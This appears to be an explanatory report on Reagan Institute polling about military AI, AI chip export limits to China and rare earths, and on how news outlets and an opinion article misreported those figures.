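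The Reagan Institute's summer 2026 poll asked about a possible trade deal in which the United States would ease restrictions on selling China "advanced American technology that could have military uses". In return, China would provide rare earth minerals and buy more American farm products. Forty-eight percent supported the deal and 44% opposed it. About 627 people answered, so the margin of error on the four-point lead is ±7.5 points, which makes the result a statistical tie.

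The question explicitly mentioned military uses, yet the large majority for restrictions disappeared when Americans stood to gain something specific. This is a good reason not to treat the 65% as unconditional support for limits. It doesn't prove that people would trade away chip limits, because the question was about technology in general, it came seven months later, and strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by 24% to 15%.

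The memo and slides for November 2025 don't break down the chip questions by party. On a related issue, the AI Policy Institute (2026) found that 77% of Republicans, 59% of Democrats and 50% of independents supported a bill to make companies in allied countries follow US rules on selling chipmaking equipment to China.

Age may matter more than party in views of China. In the Reagan survey, 78% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats called China an enemy, a gap that could be due to chance. The share was 86% among people aged 65 and over and 62% among those under 30. Both age and party are worth checking in the crosstabs for the chip questions.

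### Semiconductors, government stakes and rare earths

The November 2025 wave had four other questions about the supply of chips and the materials in them. Americans were slightly less confident about semiconductors than about AI. In "semiconductors and computing chips", 19% called the United States the best in the world, 48% one of the best and 25% not one of the best. The question combines "developing" and "producing", and the answers could depend on which of the two people were thinking of, because many American companies design chips that factories in Taiwan make.

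The survey found that 56% supported the government taking an ownership stake in companies that make products important to national security, and 35% opposed it. Opinions were less strong than on chip limits, with 24% strongly in support. The question included semiconductors as an example, but it didn't include a company name, the size of the stake or the cost.

The other two questions were about relying on China for rare earth minerals. The first mentioned that these minerals are used in batteries, chips and military hardware, so the 80% who said they were concerned had already been given some information. The second added China's share of US imports, and the total who were concerned rose four points to 84%. The share who were extremely concerned rose more, from 36% to 42%, because some people who were already concerned became more so.

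### The fall in the share naming China as the greatest threat

The survey also asks all respondents which country is the greatest threat to the United States, without offering a list. The share naming China rose from 21% in 2018 to 52% in November 2021, and was still 48% in November 2025. The Jerusalem Post reported that it fell to 36% in November 2026. If the 2026 sample was about the usual size, the margin of error on that 12-point fall is ±2.7 points, so the fall is far too large to be chance.

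The question measures which threat people put first, so China's share can fall when another threat grows, even if Americans are no less worried about China. The share naming Iran rose from 3% to 13% in a year when the United States took military action against it. Russia's share also fell, from 26% to 21%.

Questions directly about China are a better guide to how much people worry about it. In the summer 2026 poll, 75% were concerned about China developing more advanced AI than the United States, compared with 78% a year earlier, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 82% from May 2024 isn't comparable, because that question was about China developing any AI capabilities, not overtaking the United States.

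## How the findings were reported and used in policy debate

AI did not lead any of the institute's press releases on the 2023 to 2026 waves. Other subjects took the headlines, and the AI results came lower down or not at all:

| Release | What led | Where AI appeared |
|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2023 | Defence spending, aid to allies | Body: military AI, fifth of seven takeaways |
| December 5, 2024 | US leadership, defence spending | Not at all |
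| December 4, 2025 | Taiwan, Ukraine, NATO, US leadership | Body: chip limits only, fourth of ten findings |
| 2026 | US global leadership | ? |

In its 2023 release, the Reagan Institute fairly reported the plain question on military AI, including all three main answers. It was less exact about the spending question, writing that 52% favoured "continued" military spending on AI when the question was about increasing it. The release therefore understates what those respondents supported.

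In the same wave, 77% favoured more military spending overall, 25 points more than favoured extra spending on AI. The two questions were worded differently, so the gap isn't precise, but extra money for AI was clearly less popular than extra military spending in general. The institute's booklet nevertheless listed AI spending among the year's main findings.

The Reagan Institute left AI out of the 2024 release, even though Americans' view of their country's standing in AI had improved sharply in a year.

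The only AI result in the 2025 release is the 65% in favour of strict limits on "advanced AI chip sales to China". Respondents were asked about "the most advanced" chips, which is a narrower category. The Reagan Institute was more careful with a shipbuilding result in the same list, reporting that 88% wanted more manufacturing capacity "after learning of China's shipbuilding overmatch". That wording makes clear that respondents had just been given a reason to say yes. The 38% on military AI needs a similar note about what respondents had been told before they answered.

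The question mark for 2026 in the table means that readers need to check the release itself. The Reagan Institute's overview of that wave covers Iran, Israel, NATO, Taiwan and falling confidence in the military, but doesn't mention AI.

The Reagan Institute has also changed how it describes the results of the informed questions. In its 2023 booklet, it wrote that support for military AI "increased only modestly" after respondents heard about the advantage over China and the safeguards. In its 2025 slides, it presented a slightly larger rise as a clear increase. Responses to the China statement were nearly the same in both years, so the data don't explain the change in tone.

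### What journalists picked up

Breaking Defense's story on the 2025 survey, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Support for NATO Reaches New High in Reagan Institute Polling* and The Washington Times's report (2025) do not include any AI or chip results. Neither does *American Leadership and Global Posture* (2025), a summary on the website of Karl Rove, one of the survey's advisers.

It was probably hard to interest people in the AI results. The chip question was new, so there was no trend to report, and the most common answer on military AI was that it was too soon to say. By contrast, support for sending US forces to defend Taiwan had risen 12 points in a year.

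Coverage in other years was similar. Defense News' *Record share of Americans support higher defense spending* (2024) led with the 79% who wanted a larger military budget. In the first stories on the 2026 wave, The Jerusalem Post led with Israel, RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026) led with the war in Iran, and Seck's Military Times story, *America’s trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows* (2026), led with trust in the military. Seck reports that 41% had a great deal of confidence in the military, down from 70% in 2018.

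An exception is Fox News' *New Reagan National Defense survey shows Americans concerned about China*, which included an AI result from the 2023 wave. It reported that China "held the advantage" in cyber capabilities (33% to 24%) and AI (29% to 26%).

The survey supports the cyber claim as a description of public opinion, but it does not support the AI claim, because the three-point gap is within the margin of error.

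The same Fox News article makes a plainer mistake. It reported that 34% thought the United States had superior military capabilities and 28% thought China did, but those are the figures for economic strength. According to the Reagan Institute, half of Americans put the United States ahead on overall military strength. Errors like this are a reason to check figures from news stories against the survey's toplines, even when the story comes from a large outlet.

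The Washington Times made a different mistake when it reported that only 45% of respondents said the military was strong enough to deter foreign aggression. In the Reagan Institute's toplines, 45% had "a great deal" of confidence in its ability to do so and another 31% had "some", for a total of 76%. The newspaper left out the second group. The same mistake is easy to repeat with the military AI results, where leaving out "too soon to say" is just as misleading because it makes a largely undecided public look evenly divided.

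### Policy argument and the forum

The institute openly uses the survey to argue for policy. In the 2023 release, its director, Roger Zakheim, said that leaders should consider the public's views as Congress debated defence cuts. An opinion article on Fox News made much the same case, contrasting Americans' wish for more military spending with the cuts Congress was discussing. Both arguments rest on the survey's result on overall military spending, not on its AI questions.

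The Reagan Institute scheduled panels on the survey results at the Reagan National Defense Forum in 2023 and 2024. Both line-ups included Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, and Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which has a commercial interest in how much AI the military buys. The institute's announcements list the speakers but not what they said, so they don't show whether anyone cited an AI result.

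The 2025 forum programme had one panel on restoring confidence in the military and another on industrial competition with China, including in advanced AI. The Washington Times reported that the speakers on China were to include Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. A panel about AI does not by itself count as a use of the survey's AI findings.

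It is unclear how often legislators, think tanks and campaign groups cite the survey's AI and chip figures. The Congressional Record, committee transcripts and sponsors' statements on chip bills are better places to look than news coverage, which leaves out most hearing statements and policy papers.

### The chip results and the export decisions that followed

On December 8, 2025, four days after the institute released the survey, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 AI chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules so that officials would review applications to export such chips case by case, instead of starting from a presumption of denial.

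The 65% result doesn't prove that Americans opposed this decision, mainly because the question was about "the most advanced" chips. The H200 was much more powerful than the chips Nvidia could previously sell to China, but Trump kept the company's newer Blackwell chips out of the deal. A critic could say that the H200 was advanced enough to count, and a supporter could reply that the government was still withholding the best chips, which is what 65% of Americans wanted. The press release left out the word "most", which makes the critic's case look stronger than it is.

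Timing is another problem, because the pollsters finished their interviews five weeks before the announcement. Respondents heard nothing about approved customers or a payment to the government, and some Republicans may have changed their minds after a Republican president took a side.

The 65% result fits some of the bills in Congress better than others. On the day the survey came out, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE Chips Act. It would require the Commerce Department, for 30 months, to deny export licences for chips more powerful than those China could already buy. The result is reasonable evidence that the bill's general aim is popular, but not that people would choose its chip threshold or 30-month period.

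The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress review and block chip exports, much as it can with arms sales. The survey is little help in judging whether the public wants Congress to have this power, because the question was about limits set by "the US government", and someone can support strict limits while thinking the president should decide them.

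A poll that describes a specific bill is better evidence of public opinion on that bill. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll described three chip bills, but the group campaigns on AI policy, so its wording needs checking too. The Reagan survey was conducted close to the time of these decisions, but that is no reason to think it affected any of them.

### Checking Liberty Nation's article

An opinion article on the conservative website Liberty Nation uses the military AI results to reach a policy conclusion. The writer quotes the institute's assessment that 27% of respondents call greater AI integration a good idea, up from 20% in 2023. Support rises to 38% when respondents learn that "subject matter experts" believe AI could give the United States a strategic advantage. The writer concludes that "educating Americans" about the safeguards and the technological edge is the challenge ahead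 for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

All three percentages are correct. The paraphrase changes the question in several ways:

| In the article | In the survey |
|---|---|
| "subject matter experts" | "Military experts" |
| A strategic advantage | "a strategic advantage over China" |
| 27%, rising to 38% | Also 47% "too soon to say", falling to 39% |
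| Educating people on safeguards | Support of 38% before the safeguards statement and 39% after |

"Subject matter experts" could mean AI researchers, who might have made a different impression on respondents than military officers would. Leaving out China matters more, since the prospect of beating a rival may be what persuaded people. Without any mention of the "too soon to say" responses, readers can't tell that as many people were undecided as supportive, even after hearing the experts' claim.

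The survey provides almost no support for the part of the writer's conclusion about safeguards. The order of the questions may have hidden an effect, but that possibility is not a reason to expect an education campaign to work.

The part about a technological edge depends on how one interprets the rise to 38%. One interpretation is that support grows with information. Military experts do make the claim respondents were given, and someone who had never thought about AI and China would have learned something relevant from it. If so, telling more people would plausibly raise support.

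The other reading is that support grows when people hear one side's argument. Respondents heard experts' claim about what AI "can" do, but nothing from experts who doubted it. The survey also didn't measure what respondents knew about AI, so it can't show whether better-informed people are more or less supportive of it.

A Gallup poll of 3,128 adults in spring 2025 gives some support to the second reading. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that support for the United States building AI-enabled weapons rises to 53% in a scenario where another country is working on them, and strong support rises 13 points to 25%. The scenario adds a rival but no information about how well the weapons work or who controls them. The Reagan statement also mentions a rival, so competition could account for much of its effect.

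The one-sided reading is safer because it assumes nothing beyond what happened in the interview. The information reading could still be right, but testing it would take a balanced briefing and a second interview some weeks later to see whether the change lasted. Answers people give seconds after hearing a claim are weak evidence of what a public campaign would achieve.

The article also reports that 80% of respondents were concerned about dependence on China for "rare earth elements and semiconductors". The question in the Reagan Institute's toplines was only about rare earth minerals, so the 80% figure can't be cited as evidence of concern about buying chips from China.

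### How to cite a figure

1. Name the wave, such as "November 2025", and take the number from the toplines. The 2025 document carries the heading "initial topline results", while the Reagan Institute's 2023 document has "final", so check for a later version.
2. Give the exact wording, or keep every word that narrows it, such as "most advanced" or "over China". Be wary of figures known only from a summary. The 2023 booklet, for instance, puts concern about falling behind China technologically at 79% and links it to China's goal of supremacy by 2030. Before citing that, check whether the pollsters mentioned the goal to respondents.
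3. Say whether it was an informed question and, if so, what respondents had just heard.
4. Report "too soon to say" alongside "good idea" and "bad idea".
5. Use the margin that fits the claim. For a single AI result from November 2025 it is ±2.8 points. It is about ±5 for one party, up to ±3.9 for a change between waves and about ±4.3 for a net US lead.

If Liberty Nation followed these steps, its sentence about the 2025 results could read: "In November 2025, 27% of US adults said more integration of AI into military systems was a good idea, 24% said it was a bad idea and 47% said it was too soon to say (±2.8 points). After hearing that military experts say AI can provide a strategic advantage over China, 38% said it was a good idea, 20% said it was a bad idea and 39% said it was too soon to say."
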